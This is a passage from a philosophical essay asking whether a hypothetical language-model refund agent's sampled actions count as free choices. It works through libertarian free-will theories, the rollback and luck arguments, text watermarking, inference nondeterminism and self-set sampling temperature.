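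*A Scientifically Reputable Version of Indeterministic Libertarian Free Will* (Balaguer, 2012), a talk followed by replies to online comments, does not require exactly even odds. It counts a decision as free for all practical purposes if the person feels completely torn but the real probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49. If the person feels a slight preference, the decision is a "leaning" one. Libertarians could then say either that the person will take the preferred option or that the real probabilities match the strength of the preference. For the refund agent's original odds, the first would correspond to greedy decoding and the second to sampling at a temperature of 1.

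At the even fork, the refund agent has reasons for both actions and the right odds, and nothing determines which action it takes. But Balaguer denies that it chooses freely. When one commenter asked how a torn person differs from a machine that picks at random, he answered that the machine isn't conscious. He gave the same reply to another commenter, who suggested that text-mining programs would meet the theory's standard of control.

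In the theory, a torn decision is a physical event in the brain that is also the person's conscious experience of choosing. If that event is undetermined, the person's own choosing settles the matter. Caruso, in a comment on the talk, tested this with the case of Louis, who is cutting wood and feels torn between finishing the job and hurting himself. An undetermined event makes the saw blade jump and cut off two of his fingers. Louis had reasons for both outcomes, and chance settled which one happened, yet he plainly didn't choose to lose his fingers.

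Balaguer agrees, because the event that settled Louis's injury was in the blade and not in a decision Louis made. Caruso then imagines that Louis also felt he was choosing when the blade jumped. Balaguer replies that this wouldn't help, since an outside event would still have settled the outcome.

The refund agent's draw looks more like the saw blade than like a torn decision. Counting the sampler as part of the agent places the draw inside the agent but doesn't make it an experience of choosing. Balaguer argues that a person who controls a decision needn't separately control each tiny event that makes it up, just as someone can own a car without having bought each of its particles. The random number could belong to the agent in this way, but only if the larger process was already the agent's choice. Someone who thinks that choosing doesn't require consciousness could apply this argument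 to the refund agent, but would need a reason other than conscious experience to call the process a choice.

### Can the agent itself settle it?

In Kane's and Balaguer's theories, the chance is part of the person's deciding. Some libertarians think these theories still leave out the person. According to *Only what exists can cause* (2022), Roderick Chisholm and Timothy O'Connor hold that the cause of a free action is the person, a lasting individual with a special power to start new chains of causes, rather than any earlier event. Philosophers call this agent causation.

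*Incompatibilism without agent causation* (Speaks 2009) lists three things that O'Connor thinks a theory of free will must explain: how the person controls the action, how other actions are open to them, and how they control which of the open actions occurs. The refund agent lacks this last form of control, because its network sets how likely each action is, but after giving "refund" and "ask" even odds it has no further influence over which one the sampler draws.

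Counting the agent's actions couldn't reveal this failure. O'Connor writes in *Probability and Freedom* (2016) that objective probabilities govern free actions. A person with agent-causal power might therefore refund 50 out of 100 identical customers, just as the sampler would. The difference would have to lie in what produces each action. We can inspect this in the refund agent, where the odds, the random number and the order of the token list together fix the result. If the number comes from radioactive decay, the only undetermined step is the decay of an atom, which the agent doesn't cause.

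*The Generative Programs Framework* (2023) finds the same difficulty in people. If a diagram of a decision represents the choice as a chance event, the person may set the options and their odds "but not the choice itself". The network is in much the same position, since it sets the odds of each token but doesn't pick one. Agent causation is meant to give the person control over the choice itself, but it would have to be neither determined nor random, and the paper concludes that it matches no known kind of information processing. If so, no program could have this power simply by running its code.

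Agent causation has other problems. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare point out that if we explain why the person settled the matter one way by citing what they wanted, then an event has caused the action after all. If we cite nothing, the action has no explanation. Murray objects in *O'Connor's argument for indeterminism* that O'Connor's theory makes free acts undetermined only by stipulation.

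Agent causation doesn't depend on chance either. Franklin argues in *If Anyone Should Be an Agent-Causalist, then Everyone Should Be an Agent-Causalist* that libertarians aren't the only ones with reason to accept it. If a decision needs the person as a cause in addition to the events inside them, it could need this whether or not those events determine the outcome. The refund agent, which lacks such a cause when the sampler picks between two equally likely options, would then still lack it under greedy decoding.

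### What philosophers say about AI

List applies a less demanding account to AI, on which a system has free will if it is an agent with goals, has alternative actions open to it and has causal control over what it does. It needn't be conscious, and its physical workings needn't involve chance. The free will would belong to the whole AI system rather than the computer that runs it, just as people have free will and their brains don't.

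Whether a system meets List's second condition depends on the level at which we describe it. A description of every operation in the computer, including the state of a pseudo-random number generator, allows only one action, but a description of only the agent's goals and beliefs may allow several. The alternatives are real at this higher level, provided that viewing the system as an agent that chooses explains its behaviour clearly better than other descriptions do. A thermostat and a simple chess program fail this requirement. A refund agent might meet it even with greedy decoding, so its alternatives don't come from the sampler.

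List notes that most earlier writers on the question were more negative, partly because they set stricter conditions, such as unpredictability or human-like internal states. Two exceptions are John Maier, who argued in 2023 that AI systems can be agents that make choices, and Frank Martela, who argued in 2025 that agents built on language models have "functional free will". *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) addresses the draw directly and denies that the variation it produces amounts to choice or authorship.

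Kokko objects that List's theory doesn't explain how a person keeps control when their psychology leaves several actions open. At the even fork, the refund agent has alternatives but fails the difference-making test for control over which one it takes. It does better on that test when one option is much more likely than the other, whereas Kane and Balaguer hold that the choices that matter most for free will are those in which a person is torn.

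## Do different results on reruns show that the choice was luck?

If a torn person's decision is undetermined, it could have gone the other way even if everything before it had been the same. Such decisions look like luck to the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. He believes that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out, but he can't see how an undetermined act could be free either, so he calls free will a mystery.

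In his rollback argument, van Inwagen imagines God returning the universe to an earlier moment many times and letting events run on each time. Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, sets out the argument using his example of Alice, who is deciding whether to lie:

1. If Alice's decision is undetermined and God replays it many times, the proportion of lies will almost certainly settle towards a definite number.
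2. If the proportion would settle in this way, Alice's lying had a definite probability before she decided.
3. An act that has a definite probability beforehand isn't free.
4. So if Alice's decision is undetermined, it isn't free, whichever way it goes.

In Buchak's illustration, Alice lies in 35 of the first 100 replays, 326 of the first 1,000 and 3,076 of the first 10,000. The proportion seems to be approaching 0.3, as if a biased coin determined whether she lies. *Rolling Back the Rollback Argument* (2020) quotes van Inwagen on a version in which she lies about half the time. He writes that anyone who had watched 726 replays would have the "inescapable impression" that the next result would be due to chance. The original decision was no different from the replays, so it would seem to be due to chance too.

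### A thousand reruns of the refund agent

Nobody can replay a person's decision, but an engineer can replay a language agent's. They save the refund agent's context at the point where it names its action, then run that step 1,000 times with fresh random numbers. (Restoring a pseudo-random number generator's state as well would produce the same action every time. The closest match to van Inwagen's case is therefore an agent whose random numbers come from radioactive decay.)

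On average, 1,000 reruns will produce 620 refunds, 300 questions and 80 escalations. The counts vary from one batch of reruns to the next. For n independent draws and an action with probability p, the typical spread, or standard deviation, is √(np(1 − p)). For refunds this is √(1,000 × 0.62 × 0.38), or about 15. The spread grows more slowly than the number of reruns, so the proportion settles:

| Reruns | Expected refunds | Typical spread | Proportion of refunds in about 95% of batches |
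|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62 | 5 | 52% to 72% |
| 1,000 | 620 | 15 | 59% to 65% |
| 10,000 | 6,200 | 49 | 61% to 63% |

Alfred Mele has suggested a similar model of human decisions, described in *Decision Making* in The Philosophers' Magazine. In this model, a person's beliefs, desires and habits feed into a tiny roulette wheel in the brain with 1,000 slots. For someone choosing between two roads, 200 slots might stand for going left, 200 for going right and 500 for thinking a little longer. The refund agent's wheel would have 620 slots for "refund", 300 for "ask" and 80 for "escalate".

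The reruns show roughly how likely each of the three actions was before the draw, but not where those odds came from. A script that drew "refund" with probability 0.62 regardless of the complaint would produce the same counts. To tell the two programs apart, the engineer has to change the complaint. With a receipt attached, the agent would give about 800 refunds in 1,000 reruns, while the script would still give about 620. The agent's odds depend on the customer's case, which is a good reason to attribute them to its network, and the original 1,000 reruns are consistent with that.

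### Do settled proportions rule out control?

Buchak rejects the argument's first step. Van Inwagen expects the proportion of lies to settle because of the law of large numbers, but that law applies only to events that have the same probability in every trial. The argument was meant to establish that Alice's decision has a probability, so it can't assume that it does. She might lie in the first replay, tell the truth in the next 9, lie in the next 90, tell the truth in the next 900, and so on. The proportion of lies would then swing between about 1/11 and 10/11 forever. Someone who thinks that a definite probability rules out freedom can therefore still believe in undetermined free acts that have no definite probability.

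This reply doesn't apply to the refund agent, because the agent's network computes a definite probability for every action before the draw. The first two steps are true for this agent, and only the third can be disputed.

Pruss (2022) argues that settled proportions aren't evidence against control. The replays could show a person doing the same thing every time, a mixture of actions whose proportions settle, or a mixture that never settles. Pruss thinks that the same action every time would count against control, and that a mixture that never settles would either count against it or be neutral. A settled mixture can't also count against control, because then no possible result would count in its favour. One reader objected that a free person might always act in character, so the same action every time needn't count against control.

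### Alike until the moment of decision

Mele's version of the worry compares only two runs and uses no probabilities, so Buchak's reply doesn't answer it. In *Have Compatibilists Solved the Luck Problem for Libertarians?*, Kearns and Mele (2014) discuss the case of Bob, who has agreed to toss a coin at noon to start a school football game. A gambler offers him $50 to wait until 12:02. Bob thinks he should keep his word and tries his best to persuade himself to do so, but at noon he decides to cheat. In a second possible world with the same laws and an identical history until noon, his effort succeeds and he tosses the coin on time.

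The two Bobs are exactly alike until they decide, so the difference between them looks like luck. Mele asks whether the decision is any more up to Bob than the next number, 7 or 11, is up to a random number generator. He presents this as a problem for libertarians to solve and doesn't claim that it proves them wrong.

The refund agent can produce real pairs like this. Two customers send the same message and the network computes the same probabilities, but the agent refunds one and asks the other a question. We know the random number made the difference. This weakens the case for attributing the choice to the agent, because the number has nothing to do with either customer.

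Kane would reply that Bob was trying to make both choices, so he succeeded at something he was trying to do. Information Philosopher's *Where, and When, is Randomness Located?* explains that Kane calls this "plural rational control", meaning that the reasons for each option are good enough for the person to take responsibility for either result. Similarly, when "refund" and "ask" have even odds, both are sensible ways for the refund agent to handle the complaint, so neither is a malfunction.

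But Mele asked what gives Bob control over which choice he makes, and the fact that Bob would succeed either way doesn't answer that. Kearns and Mele imagine a man who is trying to decide to raise his right hand and also trying to decide to raise his left. If either effort could succeed right up to the moment of choice, we can still doubt that he controls which one succeeds.

John Fischer, a compatibilist, tries to show that luck needn't undermine control. In his example, a man decides for his own reasons to raise his hand. A machine had a 50% chance of interfering with his brain to make him decide otherwise, but it stayed idle. It was partly luck that he raised his hand, yet the decision seems as much his own as if the machine had never existed. Kearns and Mele reply that the machine is irrelevant once it is too late for it to interfere, whereas their problem concerns decisions that could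 go either way until they are made.

The refund agent's sampler selects the action in every run, including runs that end in the most likely action, so it isn't an idle machine of this kind. A closer match would be an agent that uses greedy decoding and has a random fault that could have replaced its command but didn't.

Moving the chance to an earlier point doesn't remove the luck. *Two Libertarian Theories* (Mele 2017) considers a version in which one set of Bob's reasons prevails 200 milliseconds before noon and makes his decision certain. The luck then occurs 200 milliseconds earlier. Similarly, if the refund agent samples its reasoning at random and then uses greedy decoding to name the command, the luck occurs in the reasoning.

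Greedy decoding throughout would remove the random draw, but a similar kind of luck could remain. In another version of the story, Mele puts Bob in a deterministic world where a slightly stronger wind brings him the smell of food just before noon. The smell improves his mood, and he tosses the coin on time instead of cheating. If the refund agent's two leading actions had probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, an extra space in a customer's message could reverse their order. Mele notes that in such cases, unlike in the original problem, something differs before the decision. But an extra space gives the customer no better explanation for being asked a question than a random number would.

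### An agent that disappears at the draw

Pereboom, in *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, raises a related objection to theories like Kane's and Balaguer's, on which only events cause decisions. Suppose a person's moral motives favour one action, her self-interest favours another, and the two are equally strong. The events leading up to the decision make both outcomes equally likely, so they don't settle which one occurs. If only events can cause a decision, nothing about the person settles it either, and in this sense the agent disappears.

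To settle which action occurs, in Pereboom's sense, someone has to determine which one occurs and make the difference to whether it does. The objection is clearest when the odds are even, but it also applies when one option is more likely than the other.

When the objection is applied to a person, it concerns something missing from a theory, and nobody can point to the gap in a brain. In the refund agent, the gap lies between the network's code and the sampler's. The network outputs 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08, then does nothing more until the sampler has picked a token. The random number, the probabilities and the order of the token list together settle the action, whereas nothing settles it in Pereboom's example. But neither the network nor the agent's goals can influence the random number. Even if we count the sampler as part of the agent, the agent doesn't gain the kind of control Pereboom has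 in mind.

Balaguer gives the same reply to this objection and to the rollback argument. His example is Ralph, who is torn between staying in his home town and moving to New York. If God replayed the decision 100 times, Ralph would make each choice about 50 times, but it would be Ralph who chose every time. Randolph Clarke similarly argues that nothing before a decision has to settle it, because the person settles it by deciding. Pereboom answers that settling is a form of control, which on these theories has to be causal, and that a decision doesn't cause itself. In *On a Disappearing Agent Argument* (2024), Mele criticises Pereboom's notion of settling.

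Both replies assume that the person makes a decision. If drawing "ask" were the refund agent's act of deciding, Clarke could say that the agent settles the matter by drawing it, but we would first need some other reason to call the draw a decision.

Shabo's *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* describes a case that resembles token sampling even more closely. Clara has to decide whether to accept a bet by turning a key. Scientists have secretly put a device in her head that scrambles the brain activity leading up to her decision and makes both choices equally likely, but it works only half the time. When it fails, Clara deliberates normally, and her own undetermined deliberation also happens to give each choice an even chance.

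Over many replays, Clara accepts or declines, with or without the device, and the four results are equally common. When the device works, her choice is no more up to her than which of two lights a randomising machine turns on. Shabo argues that it is hard to find anything in the other runs that gives her more power over which choice she makes. In those runs she acts on her own reasons, but she has reasons for both choices, and it still isn't clear how it is up to her which ones she acts on.

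Libertarians can reply that Clara's ordinary deliberation must differ from the device in some way that matters. They can't say this about the refund agent, because a randomiser selects its action in every run. But a sampler at temperature 1 interferes less than Clara's device in one respect, because it keeps the network's odds, while the device replaces whatever odds her deliberation had produced with even ones.

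### Can earlier conduct shape later odds?

Mele's own solution, in *A Daring Soft Libertarian Response to Present Luck* (2006), begins with how newborns, who don't yet act intentionally, grow into responsible adults. When a small child decides whether to grab another child's toy, the result may be largely luck, and the child is responsible for it only to a small degree. But children learn from what they do, and this changes how likely they are to do it again. Although it may still be luck that Bob cheats at noon, his earlier conduct helped determine how likely he was to cheat.

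Training seems to give the refund agent a similar history. In the earlier example, a reward for asking a question raised the probability of "ask" from 0.30 to about 0.44. After that update, 1,000 reruns would produce about 440 questions instead of 300.

Other people did the training, choosing the practice tasks and deciding what to reward, but that outside influence can't be enough to rule out Mele's solution. Parents and teachers also decide what to reward, and children don't choose their parents.

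The more serious difficulty is that the agent's particular acts may contribute very little to the result of training. Updates from single draws average out to changes that depend on the odds and the rewards. If trainers repeated the training with different random numbers and enough samples, the agent would act differently along the way but could end up with much the same odds. The reward would then explain those odds better than anything the agent did. In Mele's account, by contrast, Bob's own past decisions must affect the person he becomes.

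People can also decide to change themselves. Bob might notice how easily money tempts him and start avoiding gamblers. Carstensen argues that agents who can make decisions about their own motives gain an important kind of control over their inner randomness. Some luck remains, and Carstensen concludes that free will comes in degrees. The standard training update involves no such decision, since a formula changes the weights whether or not the agent would approve.

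An agent that can save notes comes closer. Suppose a refund turns out badly and the agent writes, "Ask for a photograph when there is no receipt." The program adds this note to later contexts, where it raises the probability of "ask" from 0.30 to 0.70. The agent has then changed its own odds by writing the note, without any retraining. Luck played a part in the note because the sampler drew its words, but the earliest decisions of Mele's child are largely luck too.

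### A lucky act in a stable pattern

Even if all these replies fail and the agent asked this customer a question by luck, the pattern over many runs can still be attributable to the network. By List and Menzies's difference-making test, the network's state explains why about 620 reruns in 1,000 end in a refund, though not why the agent asked a question in this run. New random numbers would produce nearly the same total, but a network that gave "refund" a probability of 0.20 would produce about 200 refunds.

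The developer or provider also affects the number of refunds by setting the temperature. The same network would give about 800 refunds at a temperature of 0.5 and about 490 at 2. Once the network and temperature are fixed, the random numbers have little effect on the total, even though they determine the outcome of each case.

People attribute patterns to one another in the same way. Anton describes an uncle who accepts a beer nine times out of ten. The nephew learns something about his uncle's tastes from this, even if nothing determined the uncle's answer on any one occasion. Similarly, a manager who finds that the agent escalates 8% of simple complaints has learned something about the agent, even though each escalation was luck.

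Something can cause a pattern without choosing it. A loaded die may land on six 62% of the time because of how its weight is distributed, but the die chooses nothing. The refund agent's pattern is a better candidate for a choice because it changes when a customer adds a receipt or the shop changes its policy. Yet the network would respond to these reasons by changing the odds of each action, while the customer receives only one action.

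Manuel Vargas, another compatibilist, suggests that luck in a single case may not matter if every possible result is justified. He imagines a society that picks at random between three equally justified ways of sharing out benefits and duties. One member, Themis, does much better under some than others, but she has no grounds for complaint whichever is picked. Kearns and Mele object that his argument ignores control. If the shop's policy allows both refunds and questions, the shop may have treated the customer acceptably, even though nothing about the agent settled that she would be the one asked a question.

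## Does it matter that the randomness is artificial and sits outside the network?

The refund agent's draw might look even less like a choice for two reasons. A deterministic procedure generates the random number, and code outside the network uses that number after the network has finished its calculation. An engineer could change either of these facts without changing the other.

### Does the chance have to be real?

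*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a digital computer with a random element, whose instructions might tell it to throw a die and store the result. Some people said such a machine had free will, though Turing would not use that phrase himself. He added that an observer can't normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because a machine that bases its choices on the digits of π behaves in much the same way.

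Suppose the refund agent takes the digits of π after the decimal point in pairs, and refunds for 00 to 61, asks a question for 62 to 91 and escalates for 92 to 99. The first ten pairs are 14, 15, 92, 65, 35, 89, 79, 32, 38 and 46, which produce six refunds, three questions and one escalation. A customer would have no way of knowing that the digits of π had fixed all ten results in advance.

Turing also describes something close to token sampling. A differential analyser, a calculating machine with continuously moving parts, gives slightly inexact answers. Turing suggests that a digital computer could imitate one calculating π by picking at random from 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. Greedy decoding would always pick 3.14, the most probable value, which might reveal the imitation.

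In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC talk from May 1951, Turing said that a machine that imitates a brain must appear to have free will. A roulette wheel or a supply of radium could produce this appearance, but he thought neither was necessary, because it is easy to design a machine that seems random to anyone who doesn't know how it works. He added that randomness, whether real or only apparent, doesn't solve the main problem of how to program a machine to think.

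Dennett takes a similar view of people in *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want*, since his model of deliberation doesn't need real chance. The considerations that occur to Jones as she compares job offers could just as well depend on what she had for breakfast. Dennett doubts that even a complete map of her brain would show whether the randomness it used was real.

Several of the theories relevant to the refund agent don't require real randomness either. A goalkeeper can't exploit a kicker's pseudo-random choices without knowing how the kicker makes them. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network according to the action and its reward, wherever the random number came from. List's account of free will allows the physical machinery to be deterministic.

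Kane, Balaguer and O'Connor require real chance, so on their theories an agent that took its random numbers from the digits of π could not act freely. Balaguer also wants the decision to be undetermined at the moment of choice. A single undetermined event, such as a radioactive decay that sets the seed when the program starts, wouldn't be enough for him. The agent would need a new undetermined number for each draw.

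But replacing the generator with a radioactive source would meet only one of these philosophers' conditions. The agent still wouldn't make an effort in Kane's sense, and it would lack the conscious experience of choosing that Balaguer requires and the special causal power that O'Connor requires. So the artificial randomness gives libertarians a reason to deny that the agent chooses freely, but real randomness wouldn't be enough for them to conclude that it does.

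A critic might object that something as important as free choice can't depend on a difference nobody could observe from outside. Turing mentions the libertarian's answer in his BBC talk, which is that if people have free will but their behaviour doesn't reveal it, a machine that imitates them perfectly is still "a mere sham".

### What changes if we replace the sampler?

Beckers treats samplers that give the same odds as interchangeable. Google has tried replacing one such sampler with another on a large scale, to mark text so that software can later identify it as coming from Google's models. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had described the basic idea in 2022, in a remark that *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* quotes. A sampler can select tokens using a secret key, so that the choices look random to anyone without the key.

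*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, Google's watermarking method. The sampler combines the key with the last four tokens to produce a seed, which determines a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The sampler then draws two candidates using the network's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, breaking ties at random. Anyone with the key can later calculate the scores of the tokens in a text. Watermarked text will contain more tokens that score 1 than chance would explain.

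Suppose the key gives "ask" a score of 1 and the other two actions a score of 0. "Ask" then wins whenever at least one of the two candidates is "ask", which has a probability of 1 − 0.70², or 0.51. The table shows the refund agent's probabilities for every pattern of scores.

| Actions with a score of 1 | "refund" | "ask" | "escalate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| All three | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
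| "refund" | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| "ask" | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| "escalate" | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| "refund" and "ask" | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| "refund" and "escalate" | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| "ask" and "escalate" | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

All eight patterns are equally likely before anyone picks a key, so the odds averaged across them are the same as the network's. The full method is a knockout tournament with new scores in each round, and Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds. Each round removes some of the remaining uncertainty, so 30 rounds would usually make one of the refund agent's actions almost certain once the key and the last four tokens were fixed.

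This matters more for an agent than for a chatbot. The refund agent may write the same few tokens before every command, such as a fixed label for the action, so the scores would be the same for every customer. A key that strongly favoured "ask" after that label could then lead the agent to question nearly everyone who sent this complaint. The odds of 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08 would hold across many possible keys, but the shop's provider might use only one. Dathathri and colleagues turn the watermark off when a sequence of four tokens recurs, but the version they tested checks for repeats only within a single reply. They acknowledge that this version makes replies to the same prompt somewhat less varied.

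Google tested the watermark on live users of Gemini, its chatbot, by sending a random fraction of requests to a watermarked model and an equal number to an ordinary one, for about 20 million responses in total. With the watermark, the share of thumbs-up ratings was 0.01% higher and the share of thumbs-down ratings 0.02% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test with 3,000 questions, people who compared replies side by side showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Google then put the watermark into regular use in Gemini and, as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), released the tool for others to use.

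The ratings are good evidence that what users value in Gemini's replies comes from the network's probabilities, since changing how the sampler chose tokens had no measurable effect on the ratings. But they are averages over millions of replies. A customer who has to answer a question because of the key would have reason to care which sampler the shop used, even if customers as a group were just as satisfied.

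Even if the sampler makes the agent's choices and a watermark key affects many of them, someone who picks the key at random, without knowing what customers will write, hasn't decided how to treat any customer. But if the provider tried thousands of keys and kept one that made the agent ask for more information instead of paying refunds, the provider would have made a choice and used the sampler to carry it out. The key can still select only from candidates drawn using the network's probabilities. If the network gave "refund" a probability of 1, every candidate would be "refund" and the key would make no difference.

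### Chance without a draw

A model can give different replies to the same prompt even under greedy decoding, which removes the sampler's random draw. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that Qwen3-235B, a large open model, produced 80 different texts when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The most common text appeared only 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

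The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store values with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000. The same thing happens when it adds the other 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds this up to 1,010.

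Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation to the way a server handles several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects the order of the additions, and an individual user can't predict how busy the server will be. People often blame parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab rejects this explanation because the calculations that produce a language model's text normally don't depend on which processor finishes first. When the researchers made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. The fix made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a server that had taken 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of the fix.

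With greedy decoding, then, another customer's request could change what the refund agent does. This is unlikely with the original odds, because the raw score for "refund" is 0.73 higher than for "ask", and rounding errors are normally far too small to close that gap. If the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, the gap would be only 0.04, and a small error might reverse the order.

Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose a way to measure this variation. A system's background temperature is the temperature at which a perfectly repeatable model would vary as much as the system does with its temperature set to zero. Because server conditions change, they define it as an average over those conditions.

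In a pilot study of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, researchers measured how often the model gave exactly the same answer to each of 200 questions. For comparison, they ran a small open model on their own equipment, generating 32 answers to each question at each of 32 temperatures from 0 to 1. The estimate is the temperature at which the small model's pattern of repeated answers is closest to GPT-4.1 nano's. The researchers also cite a study in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs that should have been identical.

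A background temperature describes how much a system varies overall, but it can mislead about a particular decision. At a sampling temperature of 0.1, the refund agent would ask a question about 7 times in 10,000. Rounding errors that produced the same overall variation might never make it ask, because they change the choice only when two tokens are nearly tied.

Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues (2025), in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, see something valuable in this variation. They argue that the network amplifies tiny rounding differences into unpredictable behaviour, and suggest that behaviour nobody can repeat might be a basis for new kinds of action and for agency in AI. (They attribute the differences partly to the arbitrary order of parallel calculations, the explanation that Thinking Machines Lab rejects.)

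Their proposal has the odd consequence that the refund agent would lose a possible basis for agency if its provider installed the fix for batch sizes, even though it would treat every complaint just as sensibly as before. The provider could restore that basis by letting other customers' traffic affect the rounding again. Unrepeatable behaviour may help a system come up with something new, but here it has no connection with the customer's complaint or the shop's policy.

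Rounding errors also count against the idea that where the randomness occurs decides whose choice it is. They occur inside the network's calculation, before it has produced any probabilities. If location decided the matter, an action that depended on a rounding error would belong to the network more fully than one that depended on the sampler. But a rounding error is no better a reason for asking a question than the number 0.71 is.

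### Networks that set their own temperature

Some designs bring the sampler's settings inside the model. *The End of Manual Decoding* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adds two small components, together called AutoDeco, to existing models. One sets the temperature and the other sets the top-p cut, and both compute a new value for every token from the network's internal activity. The researchers trained only these components and left the original network unchanged.

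On four sets of mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 46.05% with AutoDeco, which lets the model set its own temperature and top-p. It averaged 42.59% at a temperature of 1 with no cutoff and 42.50% with greedy decoding. When a prompt asked for low diversity, the model lowered its temperature by 0.11 and its top-p by 0.06 on average. Further training made such responses more than 95% consistent. This gives the model modest control over the odds, since making them more even or less even is easier than hitting an exact probability such as 8%.

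With AutoDeco, the refund agent could use a high temperature for its greeting and a temperature near zero for the command. The model would then determine how much to leave to chance, which the developer or provider decides in the ordinary refund agent. This would bring the agent closer to having a mixed strategy in Zollman's sense. If AutoDeco left the temperature at 1 for the command, the action would be less certain than the model could have made it.

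This change seems smaller given that doubling the refund agent's raw scores has the same effect on its odds as halving the temperature. An ordinary network can therefore already make an action more certain by spreading its scores further apart. AutoDeco adds another way to shape the odds, but a random number still selects the action.

Parhar (2025), in *Getting an LLM to Set Its Own Temperature*, describes a simpler method, in which a model changes the sampler's temperature by calling a tool partway through its reply. If a user asked it to work out a sum and then write an abstract poem containing the answer, it could use a low temperature for the sum and a higher one for the poem. But the model has to write the tool call in ordinary tokens, so the sampler also draws the tokens that request the new temperature.

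### Reasoning without a drawn token

A more radical design removes the random draw from the model's reasoning. A network converts each token it reads into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Soft Thinking* (2025) gives the network a blend of embeddings, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, instead of selecting a single token. If we again treat each phrase in the two-step refund example as one token, the blend would be 55% the embedding of "The policy covers this" and 45% the embedding of "The damage is unproven". The model returns to ordinary tokens for its final answer.

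The method is meant to let a model explore several lines of reasoning at once instead of committing to one. The refund agent's reasoning would then not depend on which phrase the sampler drew. *Soft Thinking* acknowledges that models are not trained on such blends and can become unstable, especially during long reasoning.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, found that models mostly fail to preserve the alternatives. They compared a model's predictions after a blend with its predictions after each of the two leading tokens alone, over nearly a million reasoning steps. The blend usually led to almost the same predictions as the most probable token. In another test, they blended two tokens with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Traces of both lines of reasoning appeared in the network's first few layers, but the one with less weight faded as the calculation continued.

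Blending therefore worked much like greedy decoding. In the refund example, a lead of 0.55 to 0.45 would in effect select "The policy covers this". Wu and colleagues then added Gumbel noise to the tokens' log-probabilities before blending them. The table shows average scores on eight sets of mathematics, science and programming problems.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B | Skywork-OR1-32B |
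|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 71.57 | 82.64 | 76.85 |
| Ordinary random draws | 78.50 | 82.35 | 82.99 |
| Blend without noise | 72.13 | 80.06 | 79.21 |
| Blend with Gumbel noise | 79.55 | 83.04 | 83.41 |

The noise works by changing which token has the most weight in the blend. With the noise values from the earlier receipt example, −0.20 for "refund", 0.90 for "ask" and 0.40 for "escalate", Wu and colleagues' formula would give weights of about 0.31, 0.67 and 0.02. The noise moves the lead from "refund" to "ask". Random numbers again determine which line of reasoning the model mostly follows, even though no sampler picks a single token.

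Developers also add randomness back when they train such a model. Without noise, every attempt at a problem would follow the same reasoning, and reinforcement learning would have no alternatives to compare. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) therefore trains this kind of reasoning with Gumbel noise.

### Does moving the machinery inside change whose choice it is?

An engineer could go further and make Gumbel noise part of the network's last layer, so that the network output "ask" instead of a list of probabilities. With no separate sampler left, someone looking at a diagram of the program would say that the network had made the choice, but the customer would face the same odds. The noise would still come after every calculation that responds to the complaint, so the network would have no more influence over the result of the draw than before.

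The agent would work differently if the engineer put the random number in its context at the start, as Gu and colleagues did with their models. The number would still come from outside and could still be artificial, but the network could respond to it before the agent acted. Chance also comes first in Dennett's answer box.

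## Is there anyone whose choice it is, and who answers for it?

No placement of the random number could turn the refund agent's action into a choice if language models aren't the kind of thing that can choose. Keshet argues that they aren't. The argument concerns moral responsibility and has four steps:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does is morally responsible.
2. An agent can commit itself only if its thoughts mean something to it and it can take its acts as its own.
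3. An agent that meets these conditions has the kind of free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models don't meet them, so they aren't morally responsible for what they do.

Someone who deliberately deceives a friend has committed herself to a course of action, and the friend can ask her to justify it. If she has an epileptic seizure and hurts him, she hasn't committed herself to anything, and few people would blame her.

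To explain the second step, Keshet compares a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard with a thermometer that reads 22°C. The person is mistaken if there is no dog, but a thermometer that gives a wrong reading is faulty, not mistaken, because the reading means something only to the people who use it. On this view, the refund agent's "ask" is like the thermometer's reading.

The third step doesn't require free acts to be undetermined, so a random draw can't supply what is missing. As Keshet puts it, "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". Longer reasoning doesn't help either. A program that generates several answers and keeps the most common one counts the answers without weighing the reasons for each.

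The fourth step relies mainly on how developers build the models. A network learns which tokens tend to follow which in human text. Keshet argues, following the philosophers John Searle and Stevan Harnad, that symbols alone can't give a system meaning. He also finds no single point of view from which a model could endorse or disown its output.

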